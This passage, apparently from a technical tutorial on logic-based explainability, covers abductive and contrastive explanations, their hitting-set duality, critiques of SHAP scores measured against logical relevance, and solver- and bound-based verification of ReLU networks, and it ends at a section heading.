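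The hard part is building the diagram. A naive Bayes classifier is a simple probabilistic model. For one with $n$ yes/no features, the upper bound on the diagram's size grows like $2^{n/2}$, which is 256 for 16 features and about $10^{15}$ for 100. Diagrams are often much smaller than the bound, but Shih and colleagues prove that building one is NP-hard, so nobody expects a method that is fast in every case.

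Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva instead describe the model as a set of constraints and query a solver, a program that either finds values satisfying the constraints or proves that none exist. They applied this method to neural networks by encoding each ReLU as linear constraints with a yes/no variable. The method avoids building a diagram, but every new input needs its own queries, as Ignatiev (2020) notes in *Towards Trustable Explainable AI*.

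The two groups explained the same voting record, from a Republican congressman. Shih and colleagues found 30 explanations for their classifier's decision, and the shortest ones fixed nine of the 16 votes. For four small neural networks trained on the same dataset, Ignatiev and colleagues found explanations that fixed three to five votes. An explanation that fixes nine votes covers 128 voting records, and one that fixes three covers 8,192.

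They suggest that the networks may generalize better. The explanations don't establish this, since they guarantee only that the network classifies all 8,192 records as Republican, not that those classifications are correct. A network that ignored most of the votes would also have short explanations.

### Why each kind of explanation determines the other

A hitting set of a family of sets shares at least one member with each set in the family. It is minimal if removing any member leaves a set that is no longer a hitting set. For the threshold unit, the minimal hitting sets of the abductive explanations $\{a,b\}$ and $\{a,c\}$ are $\{a\}$ and $\{b,c\}$, which are exactly the contrastive explanations. Conversely, a set that hits both $\{a\}$ and $\{b,c\}$ must contain $a$ and at least one of $b$ and $c$, so the minimal hitting sets are $\{a,b\}$ and $\{a,c\}$.

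This relationship holds for every classifier, and the proof takes only a few lines:

- Suppose $S$ is sufficient. If it had no feature in common with some contrastive explanation $Y$, we could change the class by changing only features in $Y$, while every feature in $S$ kept its value. That contradicts sufficiency, so $S$ hits every contrastive explanation.
- Suppose $S$ is not sufficient. Then the features outside $S$ are a weak contrastive explanation, so they contain a contrastive explanation, which $S$ does not hit.

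So the sufficient sets are exactly the hitting sets of the contrastive explanations, and the minimal sufficient sets are the minimal hitting sets. Similarly, $Y$ is a weak contrastive explanation exactly when it contains at least one feature from every abductive explanation. If $Y$ misses an abductive explanation, the features of that explanation stay fixed while $Y$ changes, so the class can't change. If $Y$ is not a weak contrastive explanation, the features outside it are sufficient, so they contain an abductive explanation that $Y$ misses.

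*On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations* (Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues, 2020) established this duality using Raymond Reiter's 1987 theory for diagnosing faulty systems. It starts with the contradiction that every feature has its present value but the model predicts a different class. An abductive explanation is a minimal set of feature values that preserves the contradiction, and a contrastive explanation is a minimal set whose removal resolves it. The duality then follows from Reiter's results, and existing algorithms for analysing contradictions can list both kinds of explanation.

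The duality holds only if "a different class" means any class other than the predicted one. A loan model might have the classes "approve", "refer to an officer" and "refuse", and a refused applicant may want to know what would get her approved. Ignatiev and colleagues show how to compute a contrastive explanation for one chosen class, but the sets they obtain are not generally the minimal hitting sets of the abductive explanations.

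One family can be much larger than the other. Suppose a model has 20 pairs of binary features and outputs "yes" if at least one feature in each pair is 1. When all 40 features are 1, there are 20 contrastive explanations, one for each pair. An abductive explanation contains one feature from each pair, so there are $2^{20}$, or about a million.

### Finding an explanation by deletion

We don't need to list every explanation to find one. Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva use a simple deletion algorithm, which *New Polynomial Classes for Logic-Based Abduction* (2011) credits to Selman and Levesque in 1990:

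1. Start with $S = N$, so that every feature is fixed.
2. Choose a feature $i$ that we have not yet tested. Ask the solver for a counterexample, meaning an input that matches $v$ on all the features in $S$ except possibly $i$ and gets a different class.
3. If the solver finds a counterexample, keep $i$ in $S$. If it proves that there is none, remove $i$ from $S$ for good.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until we have tested every feature once.

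For the threshold unit at (1,1,1), testing the features in alphabetical order gives:

| Fixed | Feature tested | Counterexample | Fixed afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a, b, c$ | $a$ | (0,1,1), score −0.5 | $a, b, c$ |
| $a, b, c$ | $b$ | none, score at least 0.5 | $a, c$ |
| $a, c$ | $c$ | (1,0,0), score −0.5 | $a, c$ |

One pass is enough because a feature that we had to keep never becomes removable later. Sufficiency is monotone, meaning that adding features to a sufficient set never makes it insufficient, since every input that matches the larger set also matches the smaller one. When we tested $a$, we found that $\{b,c\}$ was not sufficient. After we remove $b$, the set without $a$ is $\{c\}$, which is also insufficient because it is a subset of $\{b,c\}$.

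Monotonicity also makes the result minimal. Removing any single feature from the final set breaks the guarantee, so removing several must break it too, since that leaves a subset of a set that was already insufficient. Both arguments need monotonicity, and Marques-Silva (2026) notes that its absence is a difficulty for explanations that guarantee the class only with a certain probability.

However, a minimal set may not be the smallest. Shih and colleagues give the example of a university's admissions classifier with four yes/no features: work experience ($w$), first-time applicant ($f$), entrance exam passed ($e$) and good grades ($g$). For a student with all four, the classifier's decision has the explanations $\{w,g\}$, $\{w,f,e\}$ and $\{f,e,g\}$. If the deletion algorithm tests $w$ first, it removes $w$ and returns $\{f,e,g\}$, because it can't then remove any of the other three features.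 If it tests $f$ and then $e$, it removes both and returns $\{w,g\}$.

The algorithm can return any abductive explanation if we test the features outside it first, but it is hard to know which order gives the smallest one. Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva computed both minimal and smallest explanations of small neural networks on nine tabular datasets. The smallest explanations had an average of 0.1 to 2 fewer features than the minimal ones, depending on the dataset, but usually took longer to compute.

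The order in which the algorithm tests features matters more for images. The researchers explained the predictions of a network that distinguishes between two handwritten digits. When the algorithm tested the pixels from the top left corner to the bottom right, it removed the top part of the image and kept the bottom part. The researchers acknowledge that this explanation is logically correct but gives no reasonable hint of why the network chose that digit. Testing the pixels far from the centre first gave a different, equally correct explanation of the same prediction.

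### What follows from an abductive explanation

An abductive explanation gives a rule with no exceptions. For the threshold unit, the explanation $\{a,b\}$ means that if $a = 1$ and $b = 1$, the prediction is positive. If a bank correctly tells an applicant that her income and debt are an abductive explanation of her refusal, she knows the bank's model would have refused her whatever she had entered for her age or address. She also knows the model will refuse anyone else with the same income and debt. One approved applicant with these values would show the explanation was wrong.

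Rules that only hold on most sampled inputs can't be used in this way. Ignatiev compares the two kinds of rule on a small model that classifies animals. The model classifies a pit viper as a reptile, and the Anchor tool explained this with the rule "no hair, no milk, no teeth and no fins". A toad in the same dataset also satisfies this rule, but the model classifies it as an amphibian. For the pit viper, Ignatiev computed the abductive explanation "no feathers, no milk, a backbone, no fins, no legs and a tail". The model classifies every input with these values as a reptile.

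The rule is most useful when many inputs match it, but if income is a number in euros, hardly anyone has exactly the applicant's income and debt. *Logic-Based Explainability* (Marques-Silva, 2024) describes "inflated" explanations, which replace single values with sets of values. For example, if the threshold unit's inputs can be any numbers between 0 and 1, we can widen the rule to "$a$ is at least 0.9 and $b$ is at least 0.8". The score is then at least $1.8 + 0.8 - 2.5 = 0.1$, so the prediction is still positive whatever $c$ is.

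All these rules cover the whole input space. *From Robustness to Explainability and Back Again* (2023) links guarantees that hold only within a ball around $v$ to robustness tests.

### What does not follow

An abductive explanation doesn't show which features the model uses to compute its answer. The animal classifier is a simple example because it has just one yes/no question for each class. It computes the seven scores below and predicts the class with the highest score.

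| Class | Question | Score if yes | Score if no | Pit viper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amphibian | Tail? | −0.055 | 0.008 | −0.055 |
| Bird | Feathers? | 0.285 | −0.055 | −0.055 |
| Bug | Six legs? | 0.184 | −0.055 | −0.055 |
| Fish | Fins? | 0.195 | −0.055 | −0.055 |
| Invertebrate | Backbone? | −0.055 | 0.109 | −0.055 |
| Mammal | Milk? | 0.311 | −0.054 | −0.054 |
| Reptile | Venomous? | 0.029 | −0.044 | 0.029 |

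Ignatiev's explanation leaves out whether the animal is venomous, the only feature that affects the reptile score. The explanation is still correct because the six features it fixes keep every other score below −0.044, the reptile score a pit viper would have without venom. It therefore includes the features that rule out the other classes, but not the one that raises the reptile score. Similarly, the threshold unit's explanation $\{a,b\}$ leaves out $c$, even though $c$ adds 1 to the score at (1,1,1).

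This is unavoidable because the definitions use only the model's predictions. An eight-row lookup table with no weights or addition could classify every binary input as the threshold unit does, and it would have the same abductive explanations.

The guarantee is also limited to the predicted class. *Beyond Explaining Predictions* (2026) points out that two inputs can match the same explanation and get very different confidence levels. When $a$ and $b$ are both 1, the threshold unit's score ranges from 0.5 to 1.5. If a logistic function converts the score to a probability, the probability ranges from 62% to 82%.

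We can get a stronger guarantee by changing the definition. For models that return a number, Marques-Silva (2024) calls a set of features sufficient if fixing those features keeps the output within a chosen distance $\delta$ of its current value. For the threshold unit's score at (1,1,1) with $\delta = 1$, the explanations are again $\{a,b\}$ and $\{a,c\}$. With $\delta = 0.5$, we have to fix all three features.

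The guarantee also does not cover inputs that don't match the explanation. The explanation $\{a,b\}$ means that $a = 1$ and $b = 1$ ensure a positive prediction, but it does not determine the prediction when $b$ drops to 0. The prediction is positive at (1,0,1) and negative at (1,0,0). An applicant who wants to know what would change the decision needs a contrastive explanation, and preferably also the counterexample that the solver found. The contrastive explanation $\{a\}$ shows that some other value of $a$ makes the prediction negative, but does not identify that value. If the inputs can be any numbers between 0 and 1, lowering $a$ to 0.5 is not enough, because the prediction stays positive until $a$ reaches 0.25.

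An input can also have more than one explanation. The pit viper has a second one, in which "venomous" replaces "a tail". With venom, the reptile score is 0.029, higher than the amphibian score even without a tail. In their 2020 paper on duality, Ignatiev and colleagues listed all the abductive explanations for models made of many small decision trees, on six datasets. The average number of explanations per input ranged from 1.8 on a loan dataset to 59 on a dataset of German credit applicants.

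Whoever chooses among these explanations can leave out an embarrassing feature. Darwiche and Hirth describe a university classifier that admits applicants who passed the entrance exam and have at least one of four other features: a previous application, good grades, work experience or a rich hometown. Susan passed the exam, has good grades and comes from a rich hometown, but she is a first-time applicant without work experience. Her admission has two abductive explanations, the exam with her grades and the exam with her hometown. If the university tests the hometown first in the deletion algorithm, it will always get the explanation with her grades. That explanation is true, but it hides that the exam and her hometown would have been enough without good grades.

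Darwiche and Hirth therefore define a decision's complete reason as all its sufficient reasons joined by "or". For Susan, it is "passed the exam, and has good grades or comes from a rich hometown". They say a decision was made "because" of some features only if those features are its only sufficient reason, so they would not say Susan was admitted "because" of her exam and grades. *On the Computation of Necessary and Sufficient Explanations* (2022) notes that the complete reason can be short even when there are exponentially many sufficient reasons. For the model with 20 pairs of features, it is "at least one feature in each pair is 1", which replaces a million explanations.

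### Relevant and necessary features

A feature is relevant to a prediction if it belongs to at least one abductive explanation, and necessary if it belongs to all of them. In the threshold unit at (1,1,1), all three features are relevant, but only $a$ is necessary. For the pit viper, seven of the 17 features are relevant, and five of those are necessary. Each explanation contains those five and either the tail or the venom. The Anchor rule for the pit viper includes hair and teeth, which are irrelevant because the model never uses them.

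By duality, we can also identify relevant and necessary features from the contrastive explanations. If a feature $i$ belongs to an abductive explanation, removing it leaves some contrastive explanation unhit, and that contrastive explanation must contain $i$. The same argument works with the two kinds of explanation swapped, so a feature is relevant exactly when it belongs to at least one contrastive explanation. A single feature hits every abductive explanation exactly when it belongs to all of them, so a feature is necessary exactly when changing it alone can change the prediction.

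With yes/no features, changing only one necessary feature always changes the class, but changing two together may not. Darwiche and Hirth give the example of a classifier that outputs "yes" when $z = 1$ and $x$ and $y$ are equal. At (1,1,1) all three features are necessary, but setting both $x$ and $y$ to 0 leaves the output unchanged. If a necessary feature has more than two values, even changing it alone may not change the class, as when $a$ drops only to 0.5 in the threshold unit.

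An irrelevant feature belongs to no contrastive explanation, so changing the decision never requires changing that feature. But relevance describes a feature's part in one decision, and an irrelevant feature can still affect the model's answer at other inputs, even one that differs from the original in only one other feature. Suppose the university no longer considers applicants' hometowns. Susan's admission then has a single explanation, the exam and her grades, and it is irrelevant whether she has applied before. If her grades were poor, however, the university would reject her as a first-time applicant but admit her if she had applied before.

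## Do attribution scores agree with logical relevance?

SHAP can give its largest score to a feature that is logically irrelevant to a prediction, and a score of 0 to a feature that guarantees the prediction on its own. Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, found this problem while checking the SHAP software against exact scores. Exact scores usually take too long to compute, but a fast algorithm exists for certain logical circuits, which can represent binary decision trees. They built such circuits from six small datasets and compared the two sets of scores on 3,200 inputs. The software ranked the features in the same order as the exact scores for only 3.5% of the inputs.

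A better approximation could fix that. But the exact scores themselves sometimes ranked irrelevant features above relevant ones, and a better approximation would only reproduce that ranking more faithfully. In this and later papers, Huang, Marques-Silva and Létoffé describe several ways in which exact scores can disagree with relevance:

- An irrelevant feature has a nonzero score.
- A relevant feature has a score of 0.
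- Both of these happen for the same prediction.
- An irrelevant feature has a larger score, in absolute value, than a relevant one.
- An irrelevant feature has the largest score of all, in absolute value.
- An irrelevant feature and a relevant one have scores with the same sign.

Their examples assume that every combination of feature values is equally likely. This makes the features independent, so the two versions of the SHAP payoff agree.

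### A feature that guarantees the output and scores 0

Attribution scores can disagree with logical relevance even when a model has only two features. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024), in *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds*, give a family of such examples. In one, the features $x_1$ and $x_2$ are each 0 or 1. The model outputs 1 whenever $x_1 = 1$, 4 at (0,0) and 0 at (0,1).

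At the input (1,1), fixing $x_1$ guarantees the output of 1, whereas fixing only $x_2$ does not. The only abductive explanation is therefore $\{x_1\}$, and $x_2$ is irrelevant. To compute the SHAP scores, we need the average output for each set of fixed features:

| Fixed at 1 | Inputs that match | Outputs | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | (0,0), (0,1), (1,0), (1,1) | 4, 0, 1, 1 | 1.5 |
| $x_1$ | (1,0), (1,1) | 1, 1 | 1 |
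| $x_2$ | (0,1), (1,1) | 0, 1 | 0.5 |
| $x_1, x_2$ | (1,1) | 1 | 1 |

With two features there are only two orders in which to add them, so each score is the average of two differences:

$$\phi_1 = \tfrac12(1 - 1.5) + \tfrac12(1 - 0.5) = 0,$$

$$\phi_2 = \tfrac12(0.5 - 1.5) + \tfrac12(1 - 1) = -0.5.$$

Fixing $x_1$ first lowers the average by 0.5, and fixing it second raises the average by 0.5. These effects cancel, so $x_1$ gets a score of 0 even though it guarantees the output. By completeness, the irrelevant feature gets the whole difference between the output of 1 and the average of 1.5, which is −0.5.

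The exact zero depends on the probabilities. Suppose $x_1$ is 1 with probability $p$ and $x_2$ is 1 with probability $q$, independently. The scores are $(1-p)(2q-1)$ and $-2(1-p)(1-q)$. If $p$ is less than 1, $x_1$ scores 0 only when $q$ is exactly ½, but the ranking is wrong whenever $q$ is below ¾, because $x_2$ then has the larger absolute score. Relevance doesn't depend on these probabilities, as long as all four combinations of $x_1$ and $x_2$ are possible.

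### Does the problem come from numbering the classes?

If 0, 1 and 4 are labels for three classes, such as three species of animal, their average means nothing. We could just as well swap the labels 0 and 4. The classifier would still separate the inputs the same way and have the same abductive explanation, but the scores would change to −1 for $x_1$ and 0.5 for $x_2$, so the relevant feature would now rank first.

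Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI*, give a general formula for this kind of example. If the label is $\alpha$ when $x_1 = 1$, $\gamma$ at (0,0) and $\beta$ at (0,1), the scores at (1,1) are

$$\phi_1 = \frac{\alpha}{2} - \frac{3\beta}{8} - \frac{\gamma}{8}, \qquad \phi_2 = \frac{\beta - \gamma}{8}.$$

So anyone who can choose the labels can make $x_1$ score 0 by setting $\alpha = (3\beta + \gamma)/4$. A more natural choice would be to explain a model that outputs 1 for the predicted class and 0 for any other class. In this example, $x_1$ would then score ½ and $x_2$ would score 0, which agrees with their logical relevance.

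This doesn't solve the problem in general, because it also arises in classifiers whose only outputs are 0 and 1. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) gives an example that classifies yes/no inputs as the threshold unit $2a + b + c - 2.5$ does. The output is 1 if $a = 1$ and at least one of $b$ and $c$ is 1. Suppose a bank uses it to approve loans, where $a$ means a sufficient income, $b$ a clean credit record and $c$ an existing account at the bank. An applicant with an account but a low income and a poor record has the input (0,0,1). The bank refuses her, and the only abductive explanation is her income. The SHAP scores are −0.417 for income, −0.042 for her record and 0.083 for her account, although her record and account are both irrelevant.

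The same paper proves that such examples exist for any number of features from three upwards. Take two different rules, a strict one and a lenient one that approves everyone the strict one approves. Add a feature $x_n$ that selects the lenient rule when it is 1 and the strict one when it is 0. Now consider an applicant with $x_n = 1$ whom the lenient rule refuses:

- $x_n$ is irrelevant. If some of her other features, together with $x_n = 1$, guarantee refusal under the lenient rule, they also guarantee it under the strict one, so we can drop $x_n$.
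- $x_n$ has a positive score. Fixing it at 1 replaces a mixture of the two rules with the lenient one. This never lowers the approval rate, and it raises the rate when no other features are fixed.

A relevant feature can also score 0 in a classifier of this kind. Suppose the output equals $x_2$ when $x_1 = 1$ and $x_3$ when $x_1 = 0$. At (1,1,1), the abductive explanations are $\{x_1, x_2\}$ and $\{x_2, x_3\}$, so all three features are relevant. Fixing $x_1$ raises the average output from 0.75 to 1 if only $x_2$ is fixed, and lowers it from 0.75 to 0.5 if only $x_3$ is fixed. These changes cancel, and fixing $x_1$ makes no difference when neither or both of the other features are fixed, so $x_1$ scores 0.

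An irrelevant feature can even have the largest score. Imagine an alarm that sounds when it is switched on and exactly one of its three sensors reads 0. If it is switched on and all three sensors read 1, the alarm is silent. The sensor readings guarantee this whether or not the alarm is switched on, so the switch is irrelevant. But the switch scores 0.17, and each sensor scores only −0.12.

### Continuous outputs

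Létoffé and colleagues also construct a Lipschitz-continuous function of two real-valued features with the same problem, and sketch how to smooth it so that it has any desired number of derivatives. A simpler function also works:

$$f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 + 4(1 - x_1)(1 - x_2),$$

with both features between 0 and 1. At the four corners it has the same outputs as the two-feature model above. If the features are spread evenly over the interval, the four averages at (1,1) are also the same, so $x_1$ scores 0 and $x_2$ scores −0.5 again. If a sufficient set has to keep the output within $\delta$ of its present value, the only abductive explanation is $\{x_1\}$ for any $\delta$ below 1.

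This function is a polynomial with a Lipschitz constant of 5 on the unit square. Neither property makes SHAP agree with relevance, because SHAP still averages over inputs far from the one it explains, including inputs near (0,0), where the output is 4. The gradient at (1,1) is (1,0), which does agree with relevance.

### How often do the rankings disagree?

The constructions show that these failures are possible, but not that they are common. For example, with five features, Huang and Marques-Silva prove that a relevant feature scores 0 in at least 14 of about 4.3 billion yes/no classifiers, though they call their bounds fairly loose.

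For four features, they checked all 65,536 yes/no classifiers on all 16 inputs:

| Failure | Classifiers with at least one case |
|---|---|
| An irrelevant feature has a nonzero score | 99.7% |
| An irrelevant feature ranks above a relevant one | 61.7% |
| A relevant feature scores 0 | 11.9% |
| A relevant feature scores 0 and an irrelevant one does not | 4.0% |

A classifier counts towards these percentages if a failure occurs on just one of its 16 inputs, so failures are less common among individual predictions than the percentages suggest. An irrelevant feature ranked above a relevant one in about 10% of the roughly one million predictions. In a little over 1,500 of these predictions, every irrelevant feature ranked above every relevant one.

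Across the six circuits built from datasets, the share of inputs with an irrelevant feature ranked above a relevant one varied from 3% to 59%. On one dataset, at least two of the three top-ranked features were irrelevant for about a quarter of the inputs. No relevant feature scored 0 in any of the six circuits.

In their later paper with non-Boolean examples, Huang and Marques-Silva also tested two published decision trees. Irrelevant features ranked above relevant ones for 20% of one tree's 768 possible inputs and 17% of the other's 486. For five decision diagrams, the share was between 11.5% and about 33%.

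The larger tree uses a patient's age, zone of residence and symptoms. For one patient over five years old, the abductive explanations were age together with zone, and age together with the absence of vomiting. The absence of petechiae (small spots on the skin) was irrelevant but had the second-largest score in absolute value, −0.143. Zone and vomiting each scored 0.045.

Wrong rankings were therefore common in these models, whereas scores of exactly 0 for relevant features were rare. But none of the models was a neural network, and all of them had few features with few possible values. The SHAP calculation also gave every combination of values the same probability, so patients who hardly ever occur counted as much as common ones. Realistic probabilities would change both the SHAP scores and the failure rates.

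### Is relevance the right standard for SHAP?

The claim that these examples refute SHAP has had a mixed reception. According to Huang and Marques-Silva, NeurIPS rejected *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* in 2023. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (Marques-Silva and Huang, 2023) makes a similar argument, and *Communications of the ACM* accepted an extensively revised version.

The examples are correct and can be checked by hand, but it is debatable whether a SHAP score should be 0 exactly when a feature is irrelevant. SHAP measures how much fixing a feature changes the average output, whereas relevance depends on which sets of features guarantee the prediction. For the refused applicant, the positive score and the logical irrelevance both describe the bank's model correctly. People with an account are more likely to get a loan, but her low income would have led to a refusal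 with or without one.

A feature that is irrelevant at one input can still matter at others, as with Susan's university application. If the applicant raises her income, the bank will approve her despite her poor record, but only because she has an account.

The two standards can differ even on a model that is easy to understand. Suppose we add a feature $d$ with a weight of 0.1 to the threshold unit, so that the score is $2a + b + c + 0.1d - 2.5$. When all four features are 1, $d$ is irrelevant because its weight is too small to affect whether any set of the other features is sufficient. But if each feature is 0 or 1 with equal chance, completeness and linearity require $d$ to have an attribution of 0.05. This attribution reasonably describes the effect of $d$ on the score before the threshold, but it doesn't mean that $d$ helped to decide the class.

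Huang and Marques-Silva reply that researchers generally present Shapley values as a measure of a feature's influence. They quote an earlier paper's statement that a feature with no influence on the prediction gets a contribution of 0. But the axiom behind that statement applies only to features that never change the payoff, whatever other features are already fixed. In the two-feature example, $x_2$ changes the payoff when nothing else is fixed, so its score of −0.5 doesn't violate the axiom. The axiom also doesn't imply the converse, so a score of 0 doesn't show that a feature has no effect.

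They also argue from adversarial examples, which are changed inputs that get a different class. They prove that a feature belongs to some minimal adversarial example exactly when it is relevant. But these examples change as few features as possible and can change each by any amount, so the features they change are the same ones that appear in contrastive explanations. The result therefore restates the duality between the two kinds of logical explanation and is not independent evidence against SHAP.

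The disagreement therefore refutes SHAP only as a measure of relevance. The examples show that even when the scores are exact, the top-ranked features need not be the ones that settled the decision or the ones that must change to reverse it. This matters in practice because it is natural to read the ranking in either of these ways.

### Changing the game

By 2026, Marques-Silva's criticism had become more specific. In his invited talk on logic-based explanation, he blames the game from which SHAP computes Shapley values, not Shapley values themselves. He describes an alternative game based on weak abductive explanations. In its simplest form, a set of features has a payoff of 1 if it is sufficient for the prediction and 0 otherwise.

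In the two-feature example, the sufficient sets are $\{x_1\}$ and $\{x_1, x_2\}$. Adding $x_1$ always raises the payoff from 0 to 1 and adding $x_2$ never changes it, so $x_1$ has a score of 1 and $x_2$ has a score of 0.

In general, the Shapley value of this game is 0 for every irrelevant feature and positive for every relevant one. The proof follows from the definitions:

- Suppose feature $i$ is irrelevant and adding it to a set $S$ makes the set sufficient. The larger set must contain an abductive explanation. Since this explanation cannot include $i$, it already lies within $S$, so $S$ was sufficient without $i$. Adding $i$ therefore never changes the payoff.
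- Suppose $i$ is relevant. Some abductive explanation contains it, and removing it makes that set insufficient. Adding $i$ back raises the payoff from 0 to 1. Because sufficiency is monotone, no negative contributions can cancel this out.

As Marques-Silva notes, the game resembles games researchers have used since the 1950s to measure voting power. The threshold unit at (1,1,1) works like a committee in which $a$ has two votes, $b$ and $c$ have one vote each, and a motion needs three votes to pass. If the members join in a random order, $a$ casts the deciding vote unless it joins first. Its score is therefore ⅔, and $b$ and $c$ get ⅙ each.

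These scores always add up to 1, which is the new game's payoff when all the features are fixed minus its payoff when none are. They are complete for the new game but not for the model's output, so a user can no longer treat them as shares of the difference between the output and its average.

Scores that agree with relevance are also harder to compute. Exact SHAP scores are fast to compute for the circuits in Huang and Marques-Silva's experiments, but deciding whether a feature is relevant is NP-complete for the same circuits. If a method gives 0 to exactly the irrelevant features, computing its scores also decides which features are relevant, so we can't expect a fast exact algorithm for it in general. Marques-Silva describes a practical alternative to the SHAP software that uses the new game but judges sufficiency from samples of the model's behaviour. A set of features that is sufficient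 on a sample may still have a counterexample outside the sample.

### Counting explanations

Another way to turn logical explanations into scores is to count them. In 2023, Huang and Marques-Silva suggested ranking features by how often they occur in abductive explanations, with more weight on smaller explanations. The same year, Yu, Ignatiev and Stuckey proposed formal feature attribution, which scores a feature by the share of a prediction's abductive explanations that contain it. Biradar and colleagues have worked on combining abductive explanations according to axioms.

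The threshold unit has two abductive explanations at (1,1,1), $\{a,b\}$ and $\{a,c\}$. Both contain $a$, so its share is 1. Features $b$ and $c$ each appear in one of the two, so each has a share of ½. The shares add up to 2, the average number of features in an explanation.

The table compares these scores with the others for the threshold unit with yes/no inputs. The SHAP scores are for a model that outputs 1 for the positive class and 0 for the negative one.

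| Method | Scores of $a$, $b$, $c$ at (1,1,1) | Scores of $a$, $b$, $c$ at (0,0,1) |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.458, 0.083, 0.083 | −0.417, −0.042, 0.083 |
| Sufficiency game | 0.667, 0.167, 0.167 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Share of explanations | 1, 0.5, 0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |

If we have found all the abductive explanations, a share of 0 guarantees that the feature is irrelevant, and a share of 1 guarantees that it is necessary, so changing it alone can change the class. The share of $a$ at (1,1,1) is 1, so with yes/no inputs, setting $a$ to 0 must make the prediction negative.

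A share between 0 and 1 guarantees only that the feature is relevant and that changing it alone cannot change the class. It doesn't measure how much the feature contributes to sufficiency. Suppose a model outputs 1 if $x_1 = 1$, or if $x_2 = 1$ and at least one of ten further features is 1. When all 12 features are 1, $\{x_1\}$ is an abductive explanation, and so is $x_2$ together with any one of the ten. Feature $x_1$ is sufficient by itself but occurs in only one of the 11 explanations, so its share is 9%, while $x_2$, which is not sufficient by itself, has a share of 91%. The sufficiency game reverses this ranking, giving 0.51 to $x_1$ and 0.42 to $x_2$. Both methods give nonzero scores to exactly the relevant features, so we cannot use relevance alone to decide which ranking is better.

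We can't tell from either kind of score which features to fix together to guarantee a prediction. One model might output 1 if $x_1$ and $x_2$ are both 1 or if $x_3$ and $x_4$ are both 1. Another might pair $x_1$ with $x_3$ and $x_2$ with $x_4$. When all four features are 1, each feature in both models has a share of ½ and a score of ¼ in the sufficiency game. But fixing $x_1$ and $x_2$ guarantees the prediction only in the first model, and we need the abductive explanations themselves to find that out.

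## How is a guaranteed explanation computed for a neural network?

The deletion algorithm works for any classifier, but each step needs a proof that the class stays the same however the free features change. For a neural network, the proof has to come from a verifier, a program that either proves that a property holds for every input in a region or finds a counterexample. Some verifiers stop without an answer when a problem is too hard.

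### Writing the network as constraints

A ReLU either passes its input through or outputs 0, so a ReLU network is linear once we know which of the two each ReLU does. This makes it possible to use a solver for mixed-integer linear programs, which are sets of linear constraints on real numbers and yes/no variables. Take a ReLU with input $y$ and output $h$, and suppose we know that $y$ lies between a negative number $l$ and a positive number $u$. *Bound Propagation meets Constraint Simplification* describes the ReLU with one yes/no variable $z$:

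$$h \ge 0, \quad h \ge y, \quad h \le y - l(1-z), \quad h \le uz, \quad z \in \{0,1\}.$$

If $z = 1$, the third constraint becomes $h \le y$, so $h = y$. If $z = 0$, the fourth becomes $h \le 0$, so $h = 0$. Everything between the ReLUs is already linear, so we can write the whole network this way.

To test whether a set of features is sufficient, we fix those features, let the others range over their intervals, and add the constraint that some other class scores at least as high as the predicted one. If no values satisfy these constraints, the set is sufficient.

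For example, let a network have one input $b$ between 0 and 1 and the score

$$s = 1.2 - \text{ReLU}(2b-1) - \text{ReLU}(1-2b).$$

This equals $1.2 - |2b-1|$, which is never below 0.2, so the class is positive whatever $b$ is. The solver has to prove this from the constraints. A counterexample needs a score of at most 0, so the outputs of the two ReLUs would have to sum to at least 1.2. If only the first is active, the sum is $2b - 1$, and if only the second is active, it is $1 - 2b$. Both are at most 1. If both or neither are active, $b$ must be ½ and the sum is 0. None of the four cases reaches 1.2, so we can free $b$.

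The number of cases doubles with each ReLU, so twenty ReLUs give about a million. Solvers can rule out many cases at once, but in the worst case their running time grows exponentially.

### Using bounds to avoid cases

A verifier can often prove the property from bounds on the ReLUs, without going through the cases. The simplest bounds come from interval arithmetic. In the example, each ReLU outputs between 0 and 1, so the score is at least $1.2 - 1 - 1 = -0.8$. This bound is correct but doesn't prove the class, because it allows both ReLUs to output 1 at once.

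Linear bounds avoid this mistake by keeping track of how each ReLU depends on the input. When $y$ lies between $l$ and $u$, the ReLU never rises above the straight line that joins its two end points:

$$\text{ReLU}(y) \le \frac{u\,(y - l)}{u - l}.$$

In the example, this line is $b$ for the first ReLU and $1 - b$ for the second. The two lines add up to 1 for every $b$, which proves that the score is at least 0.2 without splitting into cases. A widely used method called CROWN computes linear bounds like this for whole networks, one layer at a time.

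If the bounds are too loose, a verifier can combine them with cases. De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban (2025), in *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks*, describe this procedure, called branch-and-bound:

1. Search the region for a counterexample, and stop if there is one.
2. Compute a lower bound on the predicted class's lead over every other class. If the bound is positive, this part of the problem is solved.
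3. Otherwise, pick a ReLU and split the problem in two, according to whether the ReLU's input is positive or negative. Repeat the steps for both parts.

In the example, one split is enough even with interval arithmetic. When $b$ is at least ½, the second ReLU outputs 0 and the first outputs at most 1, so the score is at least 0.2. The case where $b$ is at most ½ is symmetrical.

Bounds can also reduce the work before the solver starts. If a ReLU's input can never be negative, its output equals its input, and if the input can never be positive, its output is always 0. The solver doesn't need a yes/no variable for the ReLU in either case. *Bound Propagation meets Constraint Simplification* applies this at each step of the deletion algorithm. It first runs interval arithmetic with the features that are still fixed. If the intervals prove that the class can't change, it frees the feature being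 tested without calling the solver. Otherwise, it uses the intervals to remove yes/no variables before calling the solver. Compared with the method that Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva introduced in 2019, this reduced the time per explanation by up to 89%, with the biggest gains on larger networks.

*Slice and Explain* (Queiroz, Cavalcante and Rocha, 2026) gets a similar effect by halving a feature's range and simplifying the network separately for each half. In the example, cutting the range of $b$ at ½ settles both ReLUs in both halves. The proof has to succeed in every slice, so the explanation keeps its guarantee. With up to three slices, the method took over 40% less time for deeper networks on some datasets. On smaller networks, handling several slices often took more time than it saved.

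### Why explanations that cover all inputs stop at small networks

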